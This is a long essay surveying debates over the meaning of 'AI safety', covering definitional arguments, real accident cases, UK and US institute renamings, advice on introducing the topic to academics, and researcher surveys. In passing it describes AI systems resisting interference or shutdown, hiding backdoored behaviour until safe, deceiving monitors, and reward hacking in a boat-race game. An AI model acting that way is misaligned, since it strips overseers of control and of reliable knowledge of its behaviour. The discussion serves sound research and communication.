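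4. A research community reduces harm most effectively if it ranks projects only by the harm they are likely to prevent, and if governments choose expert advisers only for their knowledge of how to prevent harm.
5. The broad concept encourages people to work this way, and narrower concepts discourage it.
6. The field should therefore adopt the broad concept.

To support the third premise, Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a concept that limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems. They point out that most technical work experiments on existing models, and that the methods are often the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. If a researcher removes both from the training text, it would be odd to count only the removal of the bomb-making instructions as AI safety.

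Defenders of the narrow sense can reply that experiments on current models count whenever they help with future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that, of two papers reporting similar experiments, only the one that mentioned future systems would then count. The people who mention future systems will mostly be those who already accept the narrow concept, so the rule excludes everyone else. This is a reasonable worry, but their own definition has the same weakness because it also depends on a project's aim. A paper on blurred photographs would count if the researchers wanted to prevent crashes, but not if they only wanted sharper pictures.

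The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, since a community that always picks the project that prevents the most harm will prevent a lot of harm. The fifth is much less certain. Harding and Kirk-Giannini support it by comparing imaginary communities, one of which judges every project on its merits while the others automatically favour certain projects. A real field with a broad name might instead fund whatever is fashionable or easy to measure. A specialised field also doesn't have to make people neglect everything outside it, just as having cardiology departments doesn't make hospitals neglect cancer.

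They consider the objection that work on catastrophes would get less attention under the broad concept. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it doesn't. This turns the disagreement about a word into one about the size of the risks. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everyone and someone who thinks this is fantasy could both adopt the broad definition and still fund very different projects.

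A more precise name for the narrow field wouldn't satisfy them, because they object to any separate discipline that deals only with existential risk. They read Richard Ngo's "AGI safety" as another label for that discipline, and they would see harfe's suggestion as an accurate name for a field that shouldn't be separate. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop assigning "ethics" and "safety" to separate teams.

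Even the broad sense does not include all of AI ethics. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. The applicant may be owed an explanation and a chance to appeal, even if neither prevents future harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much work on justice, power and legitimacy from AI safety for this sort of reason.

### What a review of 383 papers found

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend a broad view of the field with a systematic review, a literature search that follows fixed rules. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design, training or removal. By 1 November 2023 the search had found 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers.

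They then discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383, or about one in seven, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as when an image classifier learns from wrongly labelled photographs. The next largest covered systems that people cannot monitor properly, often because nobody can see how the systems reach their decisions. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward, and a few on the existential risk from superintelligent AI.

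Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that this variety challenges the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. But their search terms made a varied result likely. "Robust" is the usual technical word for a method that copes with noise, so a search for it will find many papers about noise. They required papers to have a safety motive, which removed some of these, but probably not all. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people concerned with extinction publish much of their work, and included few papers that had not been peer reviewed. They acknowledge both omissions. The review is good evidence that a lot of published research fits the broad sense, but weak evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers work on. The search is also almost three years old.

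They also claim that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They describe the atmosphere between the groups as divisive and sometimes unhealthy. All this is plausible, but a count of papers cannot test it. The database doesn't record, for example, which researchers stayed away from a workshop because of its talk of extinction.

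### The case against one word for everything

Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, put the opposite view crudely in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He found it absurd to use the same term for protecting civilisation and for checking whether an image generator draws enough women in headscarves when someone asks for a car mechanic. He also said the confusion was deliberate and helped people obsessed with diversity. His quoted remarks include no evidence of that motive, but his complaint about the term doesn't depend on the motive.

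The two kinds of work use different methods. Someone auditing hiring software can compare outcomes for equally qualified men and women, while someone looking for deception has to find out what a model would do if it believed nobody was checking, which the model may be hiding. Experience with hiring records is little help with this. They also compete for priority, because a funder with a million dollars for "AI safety" could spend all of it on either one and describe the grant in the same words.

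Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a broad name leaves room for narrower ones, just as "medicine" covers both surgery and psychiatry. This works among specialists who use the narrower names, but it is less helpful to a member of parliament who has to decide what an AI safety institute should do.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

For engineers, "safety" names an established discipline. Safety engineers look for ways a product could hurt someone, estimate how likely each is and recommend changes. They study the people and organisations around a machine as well as the machine. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh regard much of AI safety as a continuation of this work, and compare training an AI agent in a simulation to training a pilot in a flight simulator.

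*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, uses this way of thinking to examine what actually went wrong in real failures that seemed to fit the 2016 paper's definitions.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not recognised her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had put a human operator in the car to handle such failures, but the operator had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe report that the American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A better pedestrian detector might have saved the woman, but Uber had expected the detector to fail sometimes and had neglected its precautions against this.

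The driver of a Tesla died near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. AI safety researchers call a system "safely interruptible" if people can stop it without trouble, and this car qualified because the driver could have taken over at any moment. But an override does little for a driver who doesn't realise he needs it, and investigators found that this driver had relied too much on the automation and had not understood its limits.

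A different kind of failure occurred at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change what Watson recommended. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient.

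Raji and Dobbe also discuss harm that a company causes knowingly. Netflix released viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. "Concrete Problems" would call this a side effect, like the vase broken by a cleaning robot. But the robot's designer doesn't want the vase broken, whereas a company may decide that better recommendations are worth some loss of its customers' privacy. Raji and Dobbe object to the assumption that designers mean well and only need help getting machines to do what they intend.

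Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as in theory, check their ideas against real accidents and consult people other than the developers. The Uber and Tesla cases support this well. But Raji and Dobbe picked only a few cases, for their fit with certain definitions, so they can't show how often failures have organisational causes. They present their short workshop paper as an initial investigation. Lessons from past accidents may also be of limited use for a kind of machine that nobody has used before. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point against defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They think traditional engineering has no equivalent of an AI agent that pursues its own goals, and they don't want to exclude the philosophers who study such agents.

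Raji and Dobbe both worked at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI, so the engineering and ethical critiques overlap. Dobbe trained in control engineering. Dobbe (2025), *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responds to an international report on AI risks by applying the theory of system safety to it, and makes the complaint stated in the title.

### Who sets the agenda

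Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, took this complaint to a much larger audience in July 2023 with *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models. Money and political attention were therefore going to a young field whose technical agenda, they argued, could not answer the critical questions.

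Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats an AI system as part of a larger arrangement of people, companies and laws. For instance, to judge whether a benefits office can safely use a chatbot, a researcher would ask both how often it makes mistakes and who can appeal against them. They claimed that only this approach could truly limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. The Uber case supports the view that technical work is not enough, but it does not show that technical work is unnecessary. An appeals procedure, for example, would not help if nobody could switch the system off.

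Lazar and Nelson were competing for the word "safety". Nelson had led the work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Wang points out in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) that the Blueprint followed conventional safety science by putting discrimination and bias under the heading of safety. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day workshop at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on the discussions.

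Other critics distrusted the word even in its broad sense, so a broader definition would not satisfy them. Kamala Harris, then vice president, said in November 2023 that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Brian Chen is policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) wrote that many people had applauded her for mentioning current harms, but he was uneasy that the speech still tied policy to "safe AI".

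### How separately the two communities publish

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between safety and ethics researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected 6,442 of them using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a language model to check relevance. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

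They looked at the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The three percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations between safety and ethics authors, about 47 were between two safety authors, 36 were between two ethics authors and 17 were between one of each. If those authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about 49 would have been between one of each.

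However, the method exaggerates the gap. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors are more likely to get the same label because they share the keywords of their joint papers. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the check cannot correct for it. In addition, 51% of the 4,564 authors matched both keyword lists and counted as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two unconnected groups.

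Their other results are less dramatic. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of it probably reflects how a few prolific authors connect everyone in a network like this.

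The study supports the conclusion that safety and ethics researchers write papers together less often than chance would predict. It doesn't show whether they read each other's work, and it can't show that the names keep them apart. Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that changing the names would not resolve. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, while engineers say that demands for justice are too vague to build into a system.

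### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Governments adopted the word "safety" while researchers were still arguing about it, and two soon dropped it from the names of their institutes. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

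Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's published plans of 2023, which included tests for biased outputs. Meyer (2025), writing in *Fortune*, also recalled that the institute had focused partly on social risks such as misinformation and bias. Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent most of their time, but the official remit became narrower.

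The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, but bias moved out of its remit. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. He also wrote that the government must not ignore risks from the models themselves, as distinct from people who misuse them. Research on losing control of AI therefore stayed within the remit of an institute whose name suggests protection against criminals and hostile states.

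The institute's new remit falls between the narrow and broad senses of "AI safety". It includes fraud, which does not threaten humanity's survival, but leaves out bias, which the broad sense covers. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections to that omission. AI Now was worried about the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and warned that using advanced models for national security carries its own dangers. For critics like these, "security" was a worse name than "safety" because it suggested a closer relationship with the military.

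### The United States drops the word

In the United States, the government changed its instructions to researchers before it renamed its AI Safety Institute. According to a *Wired* report summarised by the trade magazine B&T, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the institute's partners a new research agreement in March 2025. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and correct biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new one asked them to reduce "ideological biases" and no longer mentioned tools for tracking misinformation. By April, this policy had begun to affect both government scientists and their outside partners, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025).

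On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) contains the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations", which fits Krueger's view that politicians had come to associate AI safety with "wokeness".

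People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from reducing long-term risks towards innovation, speed and international competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Each described a different part of CAISI's remit. CAISI stayed within NIST and would still work with companies to test whether their models could help with dangerous tasks, including cyberattacks and the development of biological or chemical weapons. It also received tasks that had little to do with preventing harm, such as assessing the state of international competition in AI and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

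The department also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" in these tests. This could make it harder to justify work on loss of control, since nobody can demonstrate in advance what a much stronger system would do. A researcher could still argue that deception in a current model is demonstrable, so how much the phrase excludes will depend on the officials who apply it.

### What this means for academics who seek partnerships

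NIST also runs a consortium through which universities and companies contribute to its work on AI. When it first asked for members in 2023, NIST invited "all organizations interested in AI safety" that had something to contribute. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited "technically capable organizations" instead. It now wants members to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI.

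Some of the old subjects survive under other headings. NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security, and another group will write standard ways to test whether an AI system meets its requirements. "Bias" is in one group's name, but that group works with an intelligence research agency and aims to make language models more reliable for intelligence analysts. It is hard to say how much the members' daily work will change. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, although the consortium grew to about 280 members.

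The changes affect some researchers much more than others. A team that tests whether a chatbot will help someone make nerve gas can call its work safety, security or measurement without changing the experiment. But a new title wouldn't help researchers who study whether hiring software disadvantages women, because both governments changed not only the vocabulary but also the subjects they wanted their institutes to study. In Britain, those researchers could look to the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In the United States, none of the groups on the consortium's new list obviously fits their work.

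Universities that already belong to the American consortium don't have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the changes. New applicants send a letter describing what they can contribute, and NIST accepts qualified organisations in order of application. NIST also requires each university's agreement to name everyone who takes part, even people who help only informally or briefly. An academic who has doubts about the new aims therefore can't advise a colleague's project without being listed as a participant.

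## Talking to academics without starting from existential risk

Whatever the field is called, a researcher who wants colleagues to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously has to explain those dangers. Hobbhahn, whose exchange with harfe about the name began with such explanations, had discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics by October 2022. The count is approximate because it includes short chats, long conversations, group meetings and invited talks.

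Most of these academics were doctoral students, mostly from Europe. He and Nikos Bosse presented a poster called "AI safety introduction" at a symposium of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, which about 150 doctoral students attended. He showed it again at a training camp for about 200 more. He also gave talks to his own lab and to the ELLIS community. He co-founded a reading group in Tübingen, which closed because online groups were more efficient.

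Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were far from doing research, and some knew too little machine learning to discuss the details. Doctoral students could follow the technical arguments and mostly wanted to hear more, though they had already committed to a topic and needed publications. Postdocs and professors dismissed the subject most often. Hobbhahn suggested that their standing depended on their current field, that they had far more experience and power than he did, and that they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He had spoken to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued, and warned against treating this pattern as strong evidence.

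People took him less seriously when he gave existential risk as the reason for the work. He thought they suspected him of wanting attention, or of using a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify almost anything. He sympathised, because he would be just as sceptical of someone who said that overusing fertiliser would end civilisation. He couldn't think of a detailed way for that to happen, and most academics had never heard a detailed explanation of how AI could cause extinction.

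*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper about warning the general public, gives a different explanation, that people avoid reminders of their own death. If listeners lack a mechanism, a speaker can explain one first and mention extinction afterwards, but if they dislike thinking about death, the order should matter much less. Hobbhahn's conversations often turned to extinction later, which favours his explanation. However, the people still talking to him after half an hour were probably the most interested.

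### A typical conversation

Hobbhahn advised speakers to start with a technical problem such as uncontrollability or interpretability (understanding how an AI system reaches its outputs). *Marius' alignment pitch* describes his usual approach.

He would begin with a graph showing that AI models have improved as developers used more data and computing power. He would add that human intelligence is not an upper limit, since programs already beat people at chess and Go. The student would probably agree, but might object that some kinds of network don't improve so reliably.

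Next, Hobbhahn would say that powerful systems could become uncontrollable. A system that maximises a goal has a reason to preserve that goal and to stop people from interfering, because it would achieve less of its current goal if somebody changed that goal. He would offer to go into detail but wouldn't insist, since this is his most complex claim. The student might answer that AI is just a tool that does what people want, an intuition he encountered often.

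He would then point out that nobody really understands how large neural networks make decisions. People who work on them usually agree. He would describe a program that was supposed to learn to win a boat race but found a better way to score points. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) reports that the boat went the wrong way, caught fire and hit other boats. A student who designs rewards for robots may well have run into a similar problem.

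After that he would compare AI with other powerful tools, pointing out that people need a licence even to drive a car. He would also explain why caution is unlikely to come about by itself. Universities reward publications, companies and countries want to build AGI first, and a single careless developer could cause a disaster for everyone.

By now the student might ask what anyone can do. Hobbhahn would go through the current approaches and admit that he doesn't expect any of them to solve everything. He would suggest something close to the student's own work, such as designing better rewards or inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the student asked about extinction, Hobbhahn could say that there are plausible arguments that AI could cause it but experts are very uncertain.

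Hobbhahn preferred "uncontrollability" to "alignment" because it sounded less strange and didn't raise the question of whom the AI should be aligned with. He also tried to explain why some people worry, instead of persuading the student to worry too. If the student wanted something to read, he would send a paper, because doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously.

Although the advice sounds cautious, the student in this conversation hears within a few minutes that people might lose control of AI. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the poster mentions "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked whether that was already alarmist. Hobbhahn replied that starting with existential risk hadn't seemed convincing, and that a measured statement about it persuades people better than "We're all gonna die". His advice is therefore partly about order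 and partly about tone, and a calm speaker who mentions extinction in the first sentence might do as well as one who waits.

### Limits of one speaker's experience

Hobbhahn reported no comparison group and didn't say how often or when he used each opening. If he mentioned existential risk first mainly in his early conversations, other changes could explain the better reception later. He had become a doctoral student, practised his explanation and stopped trying to convert people, and the AI models he was talking about had improved. He wondered whether he had also lowered his standards.

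He was also the only judge of how people reacted. When a reader asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, he said it seemed to depend strongly on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon. A professor who thinks AI is overhyped may dismiss the risks however the speaker begins the conversation.

The effect of the better conversations is also unclear. Hobbhahn knew people who had entered the field after talking to him, but even academics who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their work. Probably nobody became convinced of a significant existential risk during a first conversation, though several people found it more plausible over time.

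A psychology teacher who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years replied to Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Much of the teacher's experience matched Hobbhahn's, but the best way to present the subject varied with the listener's politics. Left-leaning academics responded more to algorithmic bias, unemployment and concentration of power, and libertarians to censorship, authoritarian rule and military misuse. Conservatives seemed quite responsive to existential risk, which the teacher attributed to their view of civilisation as fragile.

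These were mostly behavioural and biological scientists, so the pattern may not hold in a machine learning department. It is also one person's impression, with no figures for each group. Still, it suggests that Hobbhahn's order does not suit every audience. The teacher used films such as *Terminator 2* to start conversations, whereas Hobbhahn had found academics highly sceptical of anything that sounded like science fiction.

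*Introducing AGI Safety in general, and my research in particular, to novices*, a five-minute talk for sceptics as well as newcomers, starts with the human brain. It argues that people have built nuclear weapons and wiped out species because their brains run certain algorithms, and that computer chips will probably run similar ones some day. This opening is about future AI rather than a present technical problem. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether Hobbhahn's students would have liked it less.

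In a later note for LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, Hobbhahn wrote that people had become much more receptive, and that many found it intuitively scary to build something smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. More of them than he expected had spread the message or changed what they did, though probably still fewer than one in ten. But he had spoken to few academics that year. His new audiences were mostly lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so his note is little evidence of whether academics had changed their minds.

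### "ML safety"

"ML safety" applies the same approach to the name of the field. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, used it in September 2021 for machine learning research that makes the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and unlikely but severe ones. Most of their intended readers would have called their field machine learning, so the name presents safety as part of it.

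Hendrycks and colleagues divided ML safety into four areas, one of which is alignment. Robustness means coping with attacks and unusual events, and monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where AI systems are used, such as cyberattacks. ML safety leaves out treaties and laws because they aren't machine learning research.

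Hendrycks explained this choice of words in the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (2021). He and his co-authors had avoided "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and had either kept existential risk implicit or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and expected interesting problems and prestige to attract them more readily than philosophical arguments about alignment.

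He also explained how these ordinary problems could lead to catastrophe. Machine learning researchers already study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. A similar problem can arise when a developer trains one network to predict how much people would approve of an outcome, and builds a second system to get the highest score from it. The second system is pushed toward outcomes that the first wrongly scores highly, just as an attacker looks for a picture that a classifier will get wrong. In a game, the result may be a boat that catches fire, but a very powerful system could do permanent damage to the world by pursuing a mistaken score.

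The table compares examples from the 2021 paper with the dangers that Hendrycks described in the newsletter.

| Problem | Example for machine learning readers | Possible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual events | A car should ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down | A powerful agent in an unfamiliar situation pursues the wrong goal |
| Hidden functions | A face recognition system admits an intruder who wears a particular piece of jewellery | An AI behaves well until it can safely stop doing so |
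| Detecting anomalies | A monitor warns operators about a new kind of misuse | Nobody notices an engineered microbe or a deceptive AI in time |
| Cybersecurity | A model finds and repairs insecure code | Powerful AI models spread through holes in ordinary software |

The paper's main text only hints at the more worrying possibilities. It suggests that advanced systems might learn to deceive the people monitoring them, and compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which could detect emissions tests. Hendrycks and colleagues were more explicit in an appendix, where they rated the importance of twelve problems. All twelve received at least the second of three grades, which they defined as directly reducing the risk of "potential permanent catastrophes".

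Hendrycks and a co-author wrote a longer explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum for people already interested in existential risk. In it, they said that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The forum's announcement of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, held at a major machine learning conference, likewise referred readers to the paper for the research areas and to another document for their connection to existential risk.

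This separation didn't last in Hendrycks's own papers. In June 2022 he and Mantas Mazeika published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which refers to existential risk in its title and includes a worksheet for researchers to explain how their work might reduce it. The workshop shows that "ML safety" was an acceptable title at an academic conference, but not that the name attracted more researchers than "AI safety" would have, since they may have come because of the research problems.

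### Objections to the advice

harfe's worry that silence about existential risk would preserve misunderstandings applies most to short conversations. Hobbhahn's habit of delaying the subject works if the listener stays for half an hour, but someone who leaves a poster after three minutes will remember only the opening. After hearing about interpretability, that person may think the field helps engineers find faults in their software. "Uncontrollability" is a better opening in this respect. A listener who hears that an AI might resist being switched off is unlikely to confuse the field with work on medical software, though the possible scale of the harm may still be unclear.

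Waiting to mention existential risk may also seem not fully candid. A student who takes up robustness research because it sounds interesting could feel manipulated on learning that the person who suggested it did so out of worry about extinction. Hobbhahn can answer that he told people to be honest about their uncertainty and was willing to discuss existential risk when asked. Loss of control and deliberate misuse are also real reasons to do the research, even for someone who thinks extinction is impossible. Hendrycks publicly explained his choice of words in a newsletter within weeks, but machine learning researchers who knew nothing about AI safety were unlikely to read it.

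*Poster Session on AI Safety* describes a presenter who had been given Hobbhahn's poster and made a new one, taking much of its content from the YouTuber Robert Miles and from Yudkowsky. The presenter left Miles's and Yudkowsky's names off, partly because the audience might have held the sources against the arguments. This is harder to defend than putting off talk of extinction, because listeners can still ask about extinction but can't check sources they don't know about. A professor offering a doctoral position should also mention existential risk before the student accepts, if it is the main reason for the project.

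Hobbhahn observed a third problem himself. People often asked how they could contribute, but many were more interested in making their existing work sound like safety research than in changing it. He admitted that he had done this too. He recommended politely pointing it out. He thought some people might then consider other topics more seriously, but he expected most to make no substantial change.

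Hendrycks would probably worry less about this. He wanted thousands of people to work on safety, and he thought the field should welcome people whose work helps with present as well as future dangers. On his view, someone who studies attacks on image classifiers doesn't need a new motive to contribute usefully. That is reasonable if the work is useful, but a grant for "safety" achieves little if it pays for research that would have happened anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues rated attacks on models as one of the most studied problems at leading conferences.

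A clearer test of what counts as safety research would help more than a frightening introduction, since anyone can add a sentence about extinction to a grant application. Hendrycks and his co-author tried to provide one by asking how much each kind of safety research would also make AI more capable. For example, they separated honesty, which means outputting only what the model holds to be true, from truthfulness, which also depends on how much the model knows. A team that improves a chatbot's general knowledge could call its work truthfulness research but would have a harder time calling it honesty research.

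### The Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many professors signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, who had also signed the much milder open letter of 2015.

In the same month, the center's director, Hendrycks (2023), published a summary of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website. He was presenting technical problems to one audience while his organisation warned another about extinction. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the paper was meant to give researchers something to work on, which a public warning doesn't need to do.

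The statement is good evidence that by 2023 many professors were willing to mention extinction in public. It counts against any claim that academics as a whole would refuse to take the subject seriously. But it isn't a test of Hobbhahn's advice, because the people who signed already agreed with the statement. The list of signatures doesn't include those who refused, or those who read the statement and thought less of the field. A famous professor also risks less by signing than a doctoral student who still needs a job.

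The statement is also brief and doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, which is what Hobbhahn thought sceptics lacked. The signatures may partly make up for this. The presenter in *Poster Session on AI Safety* met someone who already accepted the conclusion because the philosopher Peter Railton supposedly did. Hobbhahn had also found it useful to mention academics with some standing who took the risks seriously, and after May 2023 speakers had many more names to mention.

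Signing a statement is also much easier than researching the subject. Few of the papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review dealt with extinction, though their search ended too soon after the statement for it to have had much effect on publications.

### The advice in 2026

Hobbhahn published his advice a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. He used to ask people to consider how good GPT-3 was and imagine a similar system ten years later. In 2026, academics can try much stronger systems, so a speaker can begin with something those academics have seen a model do. This makes it easier to open with a technical topic, but it also makes a frank discussion of more powerful AI less strange.

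Academics are also more likely now to have already heard about extinction risk from AI. Wilson, in an Effective Altruism Forum post about public communication, recalls wide media coverage of the 2023 statement, though he thinks existential risk has since mostly disappeared from major media discussions. A listener who remembers that coverage may wonder why a speaker is avoiding the subject. Some speakers at academic events no longer avoid it. In slides for an ELLIS talk in November, Bereska (2023), a doctoral student in Amsterdam, listed existential risk among the reasons to care about alignment. He also appealed to his colleagues' self-interest, warning that a public scare about AI might threaten their jobs.

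Hobbhahn's advice not to start with "alignment" has clearly dated, since AAAI now has a conference track on it. The career risk has probably shrunk too, because conferences like AAAI's invite papers on subjects that doctoral students in 2022 feared they couldn't publish. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post wrote about two years later that they had seen many more submissions about existential risk while reviewing for a conference. They added that colleagues working on fake pornography and other current misuse found it hard to drop that work and switch to existential risk.

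It still makes sense to start with a concrete failure, because hearing the word "extinction" more often doesn't teach academics how AI could cause it. But there is less reason than in 2022 to wait half an hour before mentioning extinction. A speaker could describe the boat race, explain why the same mistake would matter more in a system that nobody could switch off, and then say that some researchers think such a mistake could end in extinction and others strongly disagree. That takes about two minutes, so even someone passing the poster would hear it.

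## What interviews, surveys and experiments have measured

Hobbhahn based his advice on his own impressions. Other people have asked many machine learning researchers standard questions and counted the answers, which can be used to check parts of his disagreement with harfe.

### Which terms researchers know

Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked at universities, and 38 were doctoral students.

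Of the 97 researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. "AI safety" was therefore the better-known name in early 2022, but it may not have been better understood. A researcher who had seen the term in the title of a workshop on self-driving cars could truthfully say yes, and so could one who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The academics who told Hobbhahn that AI safety was about fairness or medical AI would also have said yes.

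Gates also described the alignment problem to the researchers without relying on the name, presenting an argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of them called the argument valid, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. Researchers who knew the term accepted the argument only a little more often than those who didn't. This supports Hobbhahn's view that the arguments matter more than the label, at least when somebody explains them in a long conversation.

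The count is a high estimate of agreement because it includes anyone who agreed at one point and disagreed at another. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

When Gates's team contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said they had done something new at work because of the interview. The 15% is higher than Hobbhahn's guess of under one in ten for his own listeners, but the two are hard to compare because a new action at work could be as small as reading a paper. The follow-up also had no comparison group, and some researchers might have changed their minds anyway in a year when AI was improving quickly.

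Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. The share in the whole group is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive, none of which a new name would provide.

A later survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked how well people knew each term. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, but he found most of the safety researchers in his sample through a Cambridge fellowship he took part in.

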